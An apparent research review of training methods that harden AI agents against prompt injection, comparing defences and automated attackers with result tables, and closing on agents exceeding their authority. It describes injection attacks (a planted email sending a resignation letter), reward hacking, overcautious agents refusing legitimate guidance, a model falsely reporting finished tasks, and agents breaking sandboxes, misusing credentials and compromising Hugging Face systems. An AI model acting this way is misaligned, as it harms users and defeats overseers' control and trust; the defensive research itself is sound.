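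A full pass over the 19,157 training examples takes about 4.6 million attempts. The researchers made this feasible by running the searches for all the examples in a batch at once. Training Llama-3.1-8B took 18 hours on 16 H200 graphics processors. They also tried a search used in image classification that takes less computation. It uses gradients to adjust the numerical representations of ten extra words. None of the six versions they tried resisted static attacks better than ordinary preference training, and one cut the score on a test of general knowledge from 46.7% to 25.9%.

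The researchers tested the models with three attacks that they had not used in training. Genetic search and TAP also have a language model propose and refine injections, with up to 800 attempts per case, while PISmith gets ten. The table shows success rates on SEP.

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Genetic search | TAP | PISmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.7% |
| Usual loss, simple attacks (Meta-SecAlign) | 89.1% | 84.6% | 95.1% |
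| Usual loss, searched attacks | 29.2% | 31.9% | 23.5% |
| SecPO loss, searched attacks | 12.3% | 12.2% | 7.0% |

The stronger training attacks account for most of the improvement in percentage points, and the new loss then cuts the remaining success rate by more than half. The table has no row for the new loss with simple attacks, so it doesn't show what the loss would achieve alone. The loss didn't help against every attack. Among models trained on searched attacks, the success rate of one method that uses the model's weights fell from 8.7% to 5.8% with the new loss, but the rate of another rose from 9.7% to 10.6%.

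#### From text tasks to agents

The researchers then trained Qwen3.6-27B on the attacks saved from the Llama run. They tested it on 80 AgentDojo cases, with up to 800 attempts at each. Genetic search succeeded in 65 cases against the undefended model (81.3%), 63 against Meta-SecAlign (78.8%) and 7 against SecPO (8.8%). With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for SecPO runs from 3.6% to 17.2%. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 9 of the same 80 cases, which is too close to SecPO's result to rank the two.

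The fall from 78.8% to 8.8% reflects changes to both the loss and the attacks. The researchers did not run genetic search on AgentDojo with only one of them changed, so this result can't show how much each contributed. Their static tests on AgentDojo can't separate the effects well either, since both losses reached 0.0% after training on searched attacks. All the agents had the user's request repeated to them as an extra defence, so the figures don't reflect training alone.

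Training on searched attacks also helped on DTaP, a set of 1,838 injection cases in simulated workplaces. Attacks succeeded in 50.8% of cases against the undefended model, 45.9% against Meta-SecAlign and 7.6% against SecPO. In one case, a user asked for a patient's diagnosis, and planted text told the agent to give a plausible but wrong one. SecPO gave the right diagnosis, while Meta-SecAlign gave a wrong one. In 481 cases like this, where the planted instruction was close to the user's task, attacks succeeded 12.3% of the time against SecPO and 55.1% against Meta-SecAlign.

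SecPO's training data contained no agent trajectories, but the protection carried over to agents with tools, and even to instructions written into images, where no attack succeeded in up to 1,600 attempts. This is evidence against any general claim that safety training on plain text doesn't carry over to agents. The separate role for untrusted material may explain the transfer, because the marker around an email in deployment is the same one used around articles in training. Malicious requests come from the user and have no such marker, so the result is only weak evidence about whether refusals carry over.

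The training did not noticeably reduce usefulness either. Benign utility on AgentDojo was 90.7%, compared with 89.7% for the undefended model. However, the researchers trained and tested Qwen with its written reasoning turned off, and have not yet extended SecPO to reasoning models.

### Scoring each token

In these pairs, one response does only the user's task and the other does only the attacker's. A hijacked assistant often does both, summarizing the mail and forwarding the contracts. Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) point out in *SecOPD* that such a response fits neither side of a pair. A single score for the whole response is also uninformative, because it penalizes the correct summary along with the forwarding.

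Their remedy is on-policy distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher's judgement of its own responses. The model in training answers an attacked input. A frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, then reads the clean input followed by the same answer, and the software records how probable the teacher finds each token. The score of the token *z* at position *t* is:

*A*ₜ = log *P*₀(*z*ₜ | *x*, *z*₁ … *z*ₜ₋₁) − log *P*(*z*ₜ | *x*′, *z*₁ … *z*ₜ₋₁)

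Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. If the assistant wrote, "Delivery is on Thursday. I also forwarded your contracts," training would adjust the probability of each token in that reply according to its score.

| Token | Model in training, attacked input | Teacher, clean input | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
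| also | 0.40 | 0.001 | −5.99 |
| contracts | 0.80 | 0.30 | −0.98 |

The date is correct, so its score is close to zero. The large penalty falls on "also", where the response switches to the attacker's task. Even the teacher gives the later word "contracts" a fairly high probability, because the start of the sentence is already in its context. Training can therefore discourage the switch without changing the summary. If each response received only one score, the model would need many attempts, some with the forwarding and some without, before the difference between them became clear.

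Peng and colleagues compared three methods on Qwen3.6-27B, using the same collection of about 19,000 text tasks with simple planted instructions. The PISmith attack succeeded in 94.0% of cases against Meta-SecAlign, 61.2% against reinforcement learning with one score per response, and 9.0% against SecOPD, which scores each token. The reinforcement learning score came from a language model that judged only whether the response followed the injection. SecOPD's teacher also supplied information about how to do the user's task, so scoring each token may not explain the whole gap between 61.2% and 9.0%.

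If the assistant has already begun to forward the contracts, the teacher's input includes those first steps, so the teacher may give continuing a high score. SecOPD trains the model on its own mistakes, but the original model's scores can teach recovery only if that model knows how to recover from those mistakes.

### Keeping the agent willing to use what it reads

Dhouib and colleagues found a fault that attack success rates don't measure. In one harmless task, a user asks the agent to change a password, and the service emails a verification code. The original model reads the code and finishes the change. A model trained to resist injections stops and asks the user for the code, even though the user told it to finish without further help. Training had repeatedly penalised the model for acting on instructions in tool results and had rarely rewarded it for using legitimate guidance there.

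The researchers illustrate the fault with seven harmless tasks on Gemma-4-12B. The original model completed all seven, a model trained with Meta-SecAlign's recipe completed three, and a model trained by supervised fine-tuning completed none. In several runs, the fine-tuned model claimed to have finished when it hadn't. The researchers chose the tasks to show the fault, so these counts don't indicate how often it happens in practice.

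In the RAISED method, the model produces its own training data. It invents a small simulated environment with three to six tools, a user request and a program that checks success. It then attempts the task, and the developer keeps the trajectory only if it passes the check. Many of the tasks depend on guidance that appears only in a tool result, and the model words some of this guidance to look like an injection, so it can't solve the tasks by ignoring everything that sounds like a command. In a separate call, the model writes a real injection without seeing the user's request.

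RAISED then trains a copy of the model on each trajectory, sometimes with the injection and sometimes without it. At each position *i*, the target is the whole distribution *q*ᵢ that the original model gave to the next token in the clean run:

loss = Σᵢ KL( *q*ᵢ ‖ *P*(· | *h*′ᵢ) )

Here *h*′ᵢ is everything the model has in view, with or without the attack. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two distributions match and grows the more they differ. Suppose the original model would begin a summary with "You" 60% of the time and with "Three" 40% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning on a recording that begins with "You" pushes the probability of "You" towards 100%, whereas RAISED aims to keep the split at 60 to 40. Like SecOPD, RAISED gives feedback on every token, but the tokens come from a recorded correct run, so the model gets no practice at correcting its own errors.

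Dhouib and colleagues trained Gemma in five ways and tested it with static attacks to separate the effect of the training method from that of the data. The trajectories from Glaive, an existing dataset of synthetic tool use, did not target the fault.

| Data and method | AgentDojo: benign utility | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDyn: benign utility | AgentDyn: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
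| No training | 84.5% | 39.5% | 61.7% | 53.4% |
| Glaive, supervised fine-tuning | 73.2% | 0.5% | 17.5% | 1.5% |
| Glaive, preference optimisation | 79.1% | 1.8% | 48.6% | 2.3% |
| Glaive, distillation | 80.1% | 1.1% | 55.5% | 2.1% |
| Own trajectories, preference optimisation | 82.2% | 1.0% | 55.6% | 1.6% |
| Own trajectories, distillation (RAISED) | 83.5% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 1.6% |

All five reduced attack success to about 2% or less, but with supervised fine-tuning the agent lost much of its ability on AgentDyn, where tasks often depend on guidance from third parties. Some of that loss may come from copying another system's responses, since the other two methods used Gemma's own. The advantage of distillation over preference optimisation is less certain. On the model's own trajectories, distillation scored 60.0% and preference optimisation 55.6%, a difference of fewer than three of AgentDyn's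 60 tasks, and the results varied by a similar amount between training runs.

The targeted tasks mattered more than having the model write its own data. When the researchers stopped steering the model towards tasks with legitimate guidance, benign utility fell to 80.8% on AgentDojo and 56.7% on AgentDyn, close to the results with Glaive.

A more robust starting model had less to gain. Before training, Qwen3.8-27B fell to attacks in 5.8% of attacked AgentDojo cases. RAISED reduced that to 0.9%, but so did spotlighting, which only puts markers around tool results and tells the model not to obey anything between them. The model also completed slightly more ordinary tasks with spotlighting (89.7% compared with 87.3%). On AgentDyn, fewer attacks succeeded with RAISED than with spotlighting (0.1% compared with 0.5%), but the model again completed fewer ordinary tasks.

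All these attacks were static. The researchers also tried PISmith, but in most set-ups its attacking model never received a reward, so it had nothing to learn from. They rightly don't count this as evidence of robustness, because a better search might still find attacks that work.

### Rewarding an agent's own attempts

Preference pairs and distillation both need a good example to compare with or imitate. In reinforcement learning, the developer instead writes a rule that scores whatever the agent does. This also suits malicious requests, which have no clean version of the task. *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (Sha, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, built at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. The system trains one agent against both malicious users and malicious tools.

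A language model generated 20,000 user requests and 5,000 tool responses, each classed as benign, malicious or sensitive. A sensitive request, such as one to send files by email, may be legitimate but could do harm. During training, the agent's tool calls run in a simulated environment, and the reward depends on the situation.

| Situation | Behaviour that earns the reward |
|---|---|
| Benign request | A well-formed tool call, without asking for confirmation |
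| Malicious request | A refusal, with no tool call |
| Sensitive request | Asking for confirmation, then acting only if the user says yes |
| Malicious tool response | Warning the user and asking for confirmation, then acting only if the user says yes |

Two further checks each score 0 or 1, one for ending the response properly and one for matching the markers around the reasoning. The total reward is:

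*R* = *R*(ending) × *R*(reasoning markers) × *R*(situation)

Because the terms are multiplied, failing any check reduces the whole reward to zero.

The researchers found that their first rule for malicious requests was too easy to satisfy. It penalised any response that contained the marker for a tool call, and the model learned to attempt calls without the marker. They then added a classifier that checks whether the response refuses. The rule for benign requests has a similar weakness, because its listed conditions require a call in the correct format but not the right call for the task.

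The simulated user answers yes or no at random. If a planted instruction tells the email assistant to forward the contracts, the assistant has to ask the user, and is rewarded for forwarding them if the answer is yes. A real user has the authority to approve this, but might click "yes" without reading the question. An attacker could also keep interrupting the user with such questions. The reward for this situation doesn't require the assistant to finish the original task. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, treat asking about a planted instruction as a mistake.

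Sha and colleagues trained 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen-2.5 and report that the trained models resisted harmful requests and malicious tools much better than the originals, with no significant loss of accuracy in ordinary tool calls. In two of the safety tests, however, they count any request for confirmation as recognising the threat. An agent that always asked for confirmation would do well on those tests and lose points only on the tests of ordinary tool use. One of the two, InjecAgent, also uses static attacks, so its results don't show how well the agents would resist an attacker who adapts.

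### Comparing the methods fairly

The fairest comparison of robustness uses Qwen3.6-27B, SEP and nearly the same set of text tasks throughout. The results come from Peng and colleagues and from Chen, Peng and colleagues. The "searched attacks" are those saved from SecPO's Llama run.

| Training method | Simple attacks in training: genetic search | Simple attacks in training: PISmith | Searched attacks in training: genetic search | Searched attacks in training: PISmith |
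|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual preference loss | 93.7% | 94.0% | 60.9% | 6.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, one score per response | not tested | 61.2% | not tested | not tested |
| SecOPD | 86.7% | 9.0% | 34.4% | 0.4% |
| SecPO | not tested | not tested | 13.3% | 1.8% |

SecOPD seems much less secure against genetic search, which succeeded 86.7% of the time, than against PISmith, which succeeded 9.0% of the time against the same model. Training SecOPD on simple attacks also barely helped on DTaP, where attacks succeeded 48.4% of the time, compared with 52.4% against the undefended model. Training it on attacks found by search lowered the rate to 15.5%. These better training attacks helped both methods that the researchers tested with and without them, even though the attacks had been written against a different and much smaller model. Neither SecPO nor SecOPD was better on both tests, but SecPO's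 worse result was an attack success rate of 13.3%, well below SecOPD's 34.4%.

Reusing saved attacks also reduces the computation needed for training, because the developer does not have to repeat the search for attacks. Training Qwen3.6-27B this way took 7 hours on eight processors. SecOPD needs no outside judge, but the model has to generate a new response to each training input. RAISED stores its teacher's predictions once, which takes about 15 gigabytes for 10,000 trajectories. Reinforcement learning on agent tasks needs a simulated environment and a scoring rule that the model can't exploit, as Sha and colleagues found.

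In SecPO and SecOPD, plain text tasks were enough to teach resistance to injection. In the Gemma experiments, where every method used agent trajectories, the choice of trajectories affected usefulness much more than security. A developer who can collect only a few agent tasks might therefore do best with ones where the agent has to act on what a tool returns.

The effect on usefulness also depends on the model and on how long training lasts. After training with Meta-SecAlign's recipe, Qwen3.6-27B completed only two fewer of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, but Gemma's benign utility fell from 84.5% to 77.3%. Doubling the training of a third model, Nemotron-3-Nano, reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 4.0% to 0.7%. It also lowered the model's score on a test of short programming problems from 64.6% to 13.4%, a loss that the security results alone would not reveal.

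Other comparisons are much weaker. Wang and colleagues' Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning resisted an adaptive attack far better than Meta-SecAlign did, but the two methods also differed in their data, targets and use of written reasoning, so the result can't show that imitation is better than preference optimisation. Even results for the same defence can vary widely. Chen, Peng and colleagues report that static attacks on SEP succeeded 2.9% of the time against Qwen3.6-27B with Meta-SecAlign, while Peng and colleagues report 28.9%. This gap is larger than many of the differences between methods. The two teams share several members and used the same base model, so the gap probably comes from the test settings, such as whether the model reasoned before answering.

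## Finding attacks worth training on

Sets of training attacks can differ in number, in strength (how reliably each attack works on the agent) and in variety (how many different ways of redirecting the agent the set contains). Suppose a developer has a thousand emails that get the assistant to forward the contracts, and all of them claim that the summary is already finished. This set is large and its attacks are strong, but it has little variety. An agent trained on it could learn to ignore that one claim and still obey an email that presents the forwarding as an item on the agent's own to-do list.

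SecPO's search mainly makes attacks stronger, and it starts over for every training example. A developer can instead train a language model to write attacks and reuse that model on thousands of tasks. Large AI companies now do this for their own products.

### Attackers that learn from the agent

OpenAI built such an attacker for the agent in ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser in which the agent can click and type for the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the loop:

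1. The attacker, which OpenAI trains by reinforcement learning, proposes an injection.
2. A simulator runs the Atlas agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker revises the injection and tries again, several times over, before it submits a final version.
4. OpenAI trains the agent against the attacker, giving priority to attacks that currently succeed, and releases the new version.

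OpenAI expects its own attacker to have an advantage over outsiders, who can't see the agent's reasoning. In one attack the attacker found, an email in the user's inbox contained instructions for the agent to send her chief executive a resignation letter. When she later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the letter. OpenAI had sent a retrained agent to all Atlas users by December 2025, but OpenAI's post gives no attack success rates from before or after the training, so readers can't tell how much the update helped.

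Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe a similar effort at Google DeepMind. Several automated attack methods run continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini, the company's main model. Their main scenario is the theft of private information, and the attacker looks for a single text that works on many users:

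*δ*\* = arg max over *δ* of E[ *S*(*u*, *d*, *δ*) ]

Here *u* is a user's request, *d* is the user's private information and *δ* is the planted text. *S* is 1 if the agent makes a tool call that sends *d* to the attacker in the right format, and 0 otherwise. The attacker doesn't know the real requests or secrets, so it estimates the average from invented ones. A criminal can send a text of this kind to thousands of people with little effort. The search may overlook attacks written for one person, such as an email from a thief who knows which invoice the victim is expecting.

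DeepMind used adversarial fine-tuning to improve Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues conclude that such training can make a model harder to attack without noticeable loss on other tasks, if the developer makes a concerted effort. They also warn that the training improves resistance to known attacks, but nobody can list all possible attacks.

OpenAI has since enlarged its own programme. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that trains alongside a varied group of defending agents. A defender earns its reward by resisting the attack and finishing the user's task. The attacker may change only one tool result or a few ordinary files, and an invalid attack earns nothing. Without these restrictions, it could succeed by altering things that no outsider controls, such as how the search tool works. One of its attacks was a search result that imitated the agent's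 own reasoning, and the agent then treated the planted instruction as its own conclusion. This is the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured with probes.

OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, and earlier versions of the attacker to train each production model since GPT-5.2. The company calls the project the largest safety training run any developer has documented.

### More successful attacks, but a weaker agent

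He et al. tested whether the number of cases an automated attacker breaks predicts the security of an agent trained on its attacks. They ran PISmith and RL-Hammer, the two attackers described earlier, against undefended models on 560 cases from AgentDyn and kept every successful attack. On Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.75% of the cases and supplied 7,132 attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and supplied 4,282.

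The researchers then trained agents on each collection and tested them on 40 AgentDojo cases with one static and two adaptive attacks. The table gives the success rate of whichever attack worked best.

| Agent and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% (11 cases) | 47.5% (19 cases) |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% (6 cases) | 12.5% (5 cases) |
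| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% (10 cases) | 27.5% (11 cases) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% (6 cases) | 20.0% (8 cases) |

PISmith's attacks produced the weaker agent in three of the four set-ups, but only one difference is larger than two cases. The Llama results are also weak evidence about the value of a more successful attacker, because PISmith (27.32%) and RL-Hammer (25.18%) succeeded on nearly the same share of Llama's training cases. On Qwen, where PISmith was twice as successful as RL-Hammer, its attacks gave a much worse result with reinforcement learning and a slightly better one with supervised fine-tuning. The experiment is good evidence that a higher attack success rate doesn't guarantee a safer agent, but it doesn't show that a higher rate usually makes the agent worse.

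The 40 cases are also unusually hard, because the researchers chose them from those where static attacks had already hijacked the undefended Qwen3-4B. The percentages therefore don't estimate how often an attack would work in general.

#### Many wordings of a few strategies

He and colleagues suspect that both attackers found a few strategies that worked and kept rewording them. Rewarding only success does not push an attacker to find a second strategy once the first works everywhere. The measures PISmith and RL-Hammer use to encourage variety apply to wording, not strategy. RL-Hammer's developers reported that it met its variety requirement by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

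To test this idea, the researchers needed a measure of strategy that ignores wording. A language model first describes in general terms how each successful attack redirects the agent, leaving out details such as account numbers. Software turns each description into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then looks for a small dictionary of basic strategies that can be combined to reproduce the descriptions:

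minimise over *D* and *Γ*: ½‖*X* − *DΓ*‖² + *α*‖*Γ*‖₁

The columns of *X* are the descriptions, and the 32 columns of *D* are the strategies. *Γ* contains the amount of each strategy in each description. The first term is the error in reproducing the descriptions, and the second penalises using many strategies for one attack. Another language model then rates how fully the dictionary explains a new attack, giving a score *E* between 0 and 1.

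If an attacker keeps finding new strategies, its dictionary should explain unfamiliar attacks better as training goes on. The researchers tested this on ChatInject attacks, which imitate the markers of a conversation. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen and 0.35 on Llama, and PISmith's stayed flat or fell after the early rounds. This is consistent with both attackers having stopped finding new strategies, but the test covered only one family of attacks, and nobody has checked the language model's ratings against human judgement.

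#### A reward for new strategies

PIPETTE, the researchers' own system, adds a reward for novelty:

reward for novelty = *S* × (1 − *E*)

*S* is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails. A working attack that the dictionary explains well (*E* = 0.75) earns 0.25, and one that it explains badly (*E* = 0.25) earns 0.75. A failed attack earns nothing, however original it is. The software rebuilds the dictionary every 25 training steps and keeps the old strategies in it. A new strategy therefore loses most of its bonus once the dictionary includes it, and the attacker can't regain the bonus by returning to an old strategy.

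The dictionary from this attacker explained ChatInject much better, with scores of about 0.60 on Qwen and 0.77 on Llama. Agents trained on the attacker's attacks also had the lowest attack success rate in all four set-ups. With reinforcement learning, the rates were 20.0% for Qwen and 10.0% for Llama. With supervised fine-tuning, they were 2.5% for Qwen and 5.0% for Llama.

PIPETTE's attacker also collected the most attacks, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of variety from the effect of number. But its 8,299 attacks on Qwen were only 16% more than PISmith's, while the success rate after reinforcement learning fell from 47.5% to 20.0%. The extra attacks alone are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

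The same results show that the choice of attacks can matter about as much as the choice of training method. For Qwen trained by reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks, switching to PIPETTE's attacks lowered the 47.5% rate by 27.5 points, while switching instead to supervised fine-tuning lowered it by 35. The choice of attacks also affected usefulness. With supervised fine-tuning, Qwen completed three fewer of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks after training on PIPETTE's attacks, and 12 fewer after training on RL-Hammer's.

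Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* advises companies that buy agents to ask vendors how many distinct attack techniques they tried, because the number of successful attacks mostly reflects how much testing they did.

### Agents that learn to stop

A varied set of attacks can still teach an agent to give up whenever a tool result looks suspicious. One cause is the usual reward in reinforcement learning, which is 1 if the agent finishes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's, and 0 otherwise. An email assistant that ignores a planted instruction but abandons the summary the user requested scores 0, the same as one that obeys the instruction and forwards the user's contracts.

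PIPETTE makes two changes to this training. First, the agent learns to check two things in its written reasoning before it acts: whether the latest tool result contains an attempt to redirect it, and whether each planned tool call serves a goal the user authorised. A language model judges whether the agent made these checks, and the agent earns part of its reward for making them.

The second change scores individual tokens. The developer planted the attack and so knows exactly where it is. After the agent has responded, the software calculates how probable each token of the response would have been if the agent had also received a hint. One hint, *g*⁺, tells the agent to ignore the planted text, and the other, *g*⁻, tells it to follow that text. The score of the token *z* at position *t* is:

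*r*ₜ = log *P*(*z*ₜ | *H*′, *g*⁺, *z*₁ … *z*ₜ₋₁) − log *P*(*z*ₜ | *H*′, *g*⁻, *z*₁ … *z*ₜ₋₁)

*H*′ is everything the agent has in view, including the attack. The email assistant might receive these scores (the probabilities are invented):

| What the next token begins | Probability with *g*⁺ | Probability with *g*⁻ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The summary | 0.60 | 0.05 | 2.48 |
| A call that forwards the contracts | 0.02 | 0.70 | −3.56 |
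| An apology that ends the task | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0 |

The apology scores zero because neither hint calls for it, while the summary earns credit, so training reinforces carrying on with the task. Using two hints also cancels effects they share. With only one hint, the agent might earn credit for format changes that any added text would cause. The software subtracts the batch's average score, limits the result to between −2 and 2, and adds a tenth of it to the score for the whole trajectory.

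SecOPD also scores tokens, but its teacher is given a copy of the input without the attack. PIPETTE keeps the attack in the input and scores tokens using the agent's own behaviour under the two hints.

He and colleagues added these parts one at a time and trained Qwen3-4B on the same attacks each time. They measured the first two columns with ChatInject.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Attack success rate | Utility under attack | Benign utility |
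|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.19% | 31.90% | 61.86% |
| Usual reward | 3.57% | 45.48% | 59.79% |
| Usual reward and checks | 2.38% | 56.90% | 60.82% |
| Usual reward, checks and token scores | 1.43% | 58.10% | 64.95% |

The usual reward and the checks each raised utility under attack by more than 11 points. The token scores added little to utility under attack. Their clearest benefit was on clean tasks, where the agent completed 63 of 97 instead of 59, though that is a small difference to attribute to one part of the method.

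The complete system also held up well against genetic search, which made up to 248 attempts on each of the 40 hard cases.

| Agent | Before training | With an earlier trained defence | With PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 12.5% (Meta-SecAlign) | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 30.0% (SecOPD) | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | 92.5% (instruction hierarchy) | 10.0% |

The two 92.5% figures for GPT-OSS-20B are the same result, because OpenAI had already trained that model on the instruction hierarchy. PIPETTE had an advantage in this comparison because it trained on agent tasks with email, calendar and banking tools that also appear in AgentDojo, whereas Meta-SecAlign and SecOPD trained on text tasks. The search also used a model with only four billion parameters and no instructions aimed at PIPETTE's defence. After training, the larger Qwen model completed 90 of 97 clean tasks,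 compared with 91 before, but its utility under genetic search fell from 97.5% to 90.0%.

### Varying the place as well as the attack

An agent may also meet familiar attacks in a new setting, such as a hospital's billing system or a hotel's booking records. Researchers usually build test environments by hand, which limits how many kinds of workplace training can cover. In *ToolHazard*, Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026) had language models generate the environments as working programs, each with its own records, rules and tools. One agent then tried the tools while another checked that they behaved correctly.

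The system looks for text fields in such a program that an outsider could write to and that the agent reads during its task, such as a customer's comment. It plants an instruction there using one of six fixed strategies, and short programs check the final records to see which tasks the agent carried out. Generating an environment cost about $0.59, and each attack added about $0.05. The researchers obtained 1,040 training cases in 60 environments and kept 28 other environments for testing.

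They compared Qwen3-8B after this training with a version that received similar training without attacks.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Attack success on ToolHazard's tests | Attack success on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.10% | 29.16% |
| Without attacks | 19.27% | 27.08% |
| With attacks | 18.06% | 18.34% |

Nearly all the improvement on ToolHazard's own tests came from practice at ordinary tasks, but most of the improvement on AgentDojo came from training on attacks, which is better evidence that the security training transferred to other environments. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, ordinary practice alone raised the success rate of attacks on ToolHazard's tests from 25.05% to 32.41%, and adding attacks to the training brought it down to 22.76%.

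Attacks that used unfamiliar strategies were harder for the model to resist than attacks in unfamiliar places. Mou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on three of the six strategies and tested it on the other three. The success rate of those other attacks fell from 37.19% to 26.92%, but training without any attacks had already lowered it to 28.75%. Training on the three strategies therefore contributed less than two percentage points against the others. Training on all six lowered the rate only to 25.45%, so these attacks remained difficult even after the model had trained on them.

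The choice of attack strategy also affects how secure an agent appears. The success rate against GPT-5 ranged from 1.18% to 59.14% across the six strategies, so a developer who tested only the weakest would have concluded that the model was almost immune.

### Training attacker and defender together

Attacks collected at the start of training become less useful as the agent learns to resist them. In *AgentSafeEvo*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) therefore trained an attacker and a defending agent at the same time, both based on Qwen3-8B. The attacker writes whole tasks, including the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tool results. It can produce malicious requests and misleading tools as well as prompt injections.

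The defender attempts each task several times. A language model scores each attempt +1 or −1 for safety and +1 or −1 for doing whatever was legitimate in the task. A defender that stops work because of a planted instruction gets 1 − 1 = 0, while one that ignores the instruction and finishes gets 2. Refusing an entirely harmful request also gets 2. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's average score.

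This reward alone can favour tasks that teach the defender nothing. If the defender scores −2 on every attempt at a task, the attacker earns the maximum reward, but the defender has no better attempt to learn from. A task on which the defender scores 2 half the time and −2 the other half is more informative. The researchers therefore give more weight to tasks on which the defender's scores vary when training both models.

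They compared the result with a defender trained against an attacker that wrote new tasks but did not itself improve.

| Test and measure (lower is safer) | No training | Fixed attacker | Improving attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm, harm score | 50.37 | 30.00 | 6.53 |
| Agent-SafetyBench, attack success | 49.11% | 31.01% | 17.84% |
| MCP Security Bench, attack success | 60.43% | 38.64% | 31.25% |
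| AgentDojo, attack success | 22.20% | 6.71% | 6.18% |

The improving attacker helped most on AgentHarm, which consists of malicious requests. On AgentDojo's prompt injections, it barely lowered the attack success rate, though utility under attack rose from 61.43% to 66.52%. Part of the benefit came from the weighting, since an improving attacker without the weighting lowered the attack success rate on Agent-SafetyBench only to 22.91%.

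The final defender was still far from safe against the attacker it trained against, which had also improved. That attacker succeeded 92.59% of the time against the original model and 49.82% of the time against the final defender. The low rates in the table come from static attacks.

### Whether other attackers would find the same weaknesses

A developer's attacker is useful for defence only to the extent that it finds the weaknesses real attackers will find. Some weaknesses are common to many models. The final AgentSafeEvo attacker had trained only against Qwen3-8B, but its success rate against Llama-3.3-70B was 80.7%, up from 43.7% before that training, and its success rate against GPT-5 was 22.5%, up from 12.3%. SecPO's saved attacks, which a search had tailored to a small Llama model, also helped protect a larger Qwen model.

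However, *Agent Against Agent* (2026) reports that the attack patterns models learn through reinforcement learning transfer poorly to new targets. Training GPT-Red against a varied group of defenders is meant to reduce this problem, since an attacker that faces many agents gains less from exploiting the quirks of one. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues report that GPT-Red worked against models and environments that were not in its training, and broke more scenarios than human testers did. But it could still miss some of the attacks that people find.

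An attacker may also find nothing to learn from, as PISmith did in most of the RAISED tests. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports the same problem for RL-Hammer and PISmith against frontier models, and addresses it by training the attacker on a series of increasingly robust targets. PIPETTE could face a similar problem in a second round, because its trained agents resist most attacks. He et al. ran only one round, and because it targeted the original models, it couldn't reveal weaknesses that exist only in the retrained agents.

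Developers could learn more about such gaps by measuring how many attack techniques their automated attackers cover. Most automated attackers are designed for success and efficiency, not explicitly for variety, according to *AutoPI* (2026). The paper adds that Google rewards new techniques in its testing of Gemini 4 but publishes no coverage figures. *AutoPI* works through a fixed catalogue of injection techniques and reports how many its attacker covered. Developers could compare their attackers using a shared catalogue, although it would miss any technique not on the list.

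## Training agents not to exceed their own authority

An agent takes an unauthorised action when something blocks its legitimate goal and it breaks a rule to get past. In summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems in this way. These actions involve no attacker or planted text, unlike planted instructions, which an automated attacker can supply by the thousand for training.

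### What an agent is authorised to do

An agent's authorised scope consists of the actions its user or operator permits for a task and the systems and data it may act on. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to write the scope into every prompt, including the targets, permitted actions and network limits. Ordinary users rarely do this. Someone who asks an email assistant to send the quarterly report doesn't list the accounts it must not log in to. The assistant has to infer such limits from the purpose of the request and the user's own access rights, since users can't grant access they don't have.

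The email assistant was allowed to open the shared note, but finding an administrator's password there did not give it permission to log in. The same applies to credentials on the open internet. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion describes an agent that needed a missing file during a training run in May 2026. The agent had internet access, so searching Hugging Face's public website was plausibly within its scope. It then tried to find the file with a Hugging Face user's access token, which was already exposed online. The exposure made the token easy to use, but the account still belonged to someone else.

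A blocked network route is harder to judge because the agent may see the same error message whether a download server is down or the operator closed the route to keep the agent off the internet. Trying a second approved server is ordinary competence when the first is down, but it defeats the purpose of a deliberate block. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which the developers told a model to post its results on a machine-learning contest only to Slack, but the contest's own instructions called for a submission on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and then submitted the results to GitHub. Earlier models had given up on the submission at that point.

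A permission can also technically allow an action that it was not granted for. OpenAI had given its agents a shared credential for fetching software packages from an internal service. Some of the agents used it to leave notes there for other agents, which required no break-in but was not the credential's purpose. One way to judge such cases is to ask whether the person who granted the permission would still agree after hearing the plan. That person might not mind a temporary file in the wrong folder, so the answer depends on the stakes as well as the rule, which makes training examples hard to label.

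### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test in which agents had to break into practice targets. Some of the agents got onto the internet, and between July 11 and 13 they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. They were trying to pass the test, and nobody had asked them to attack the company.

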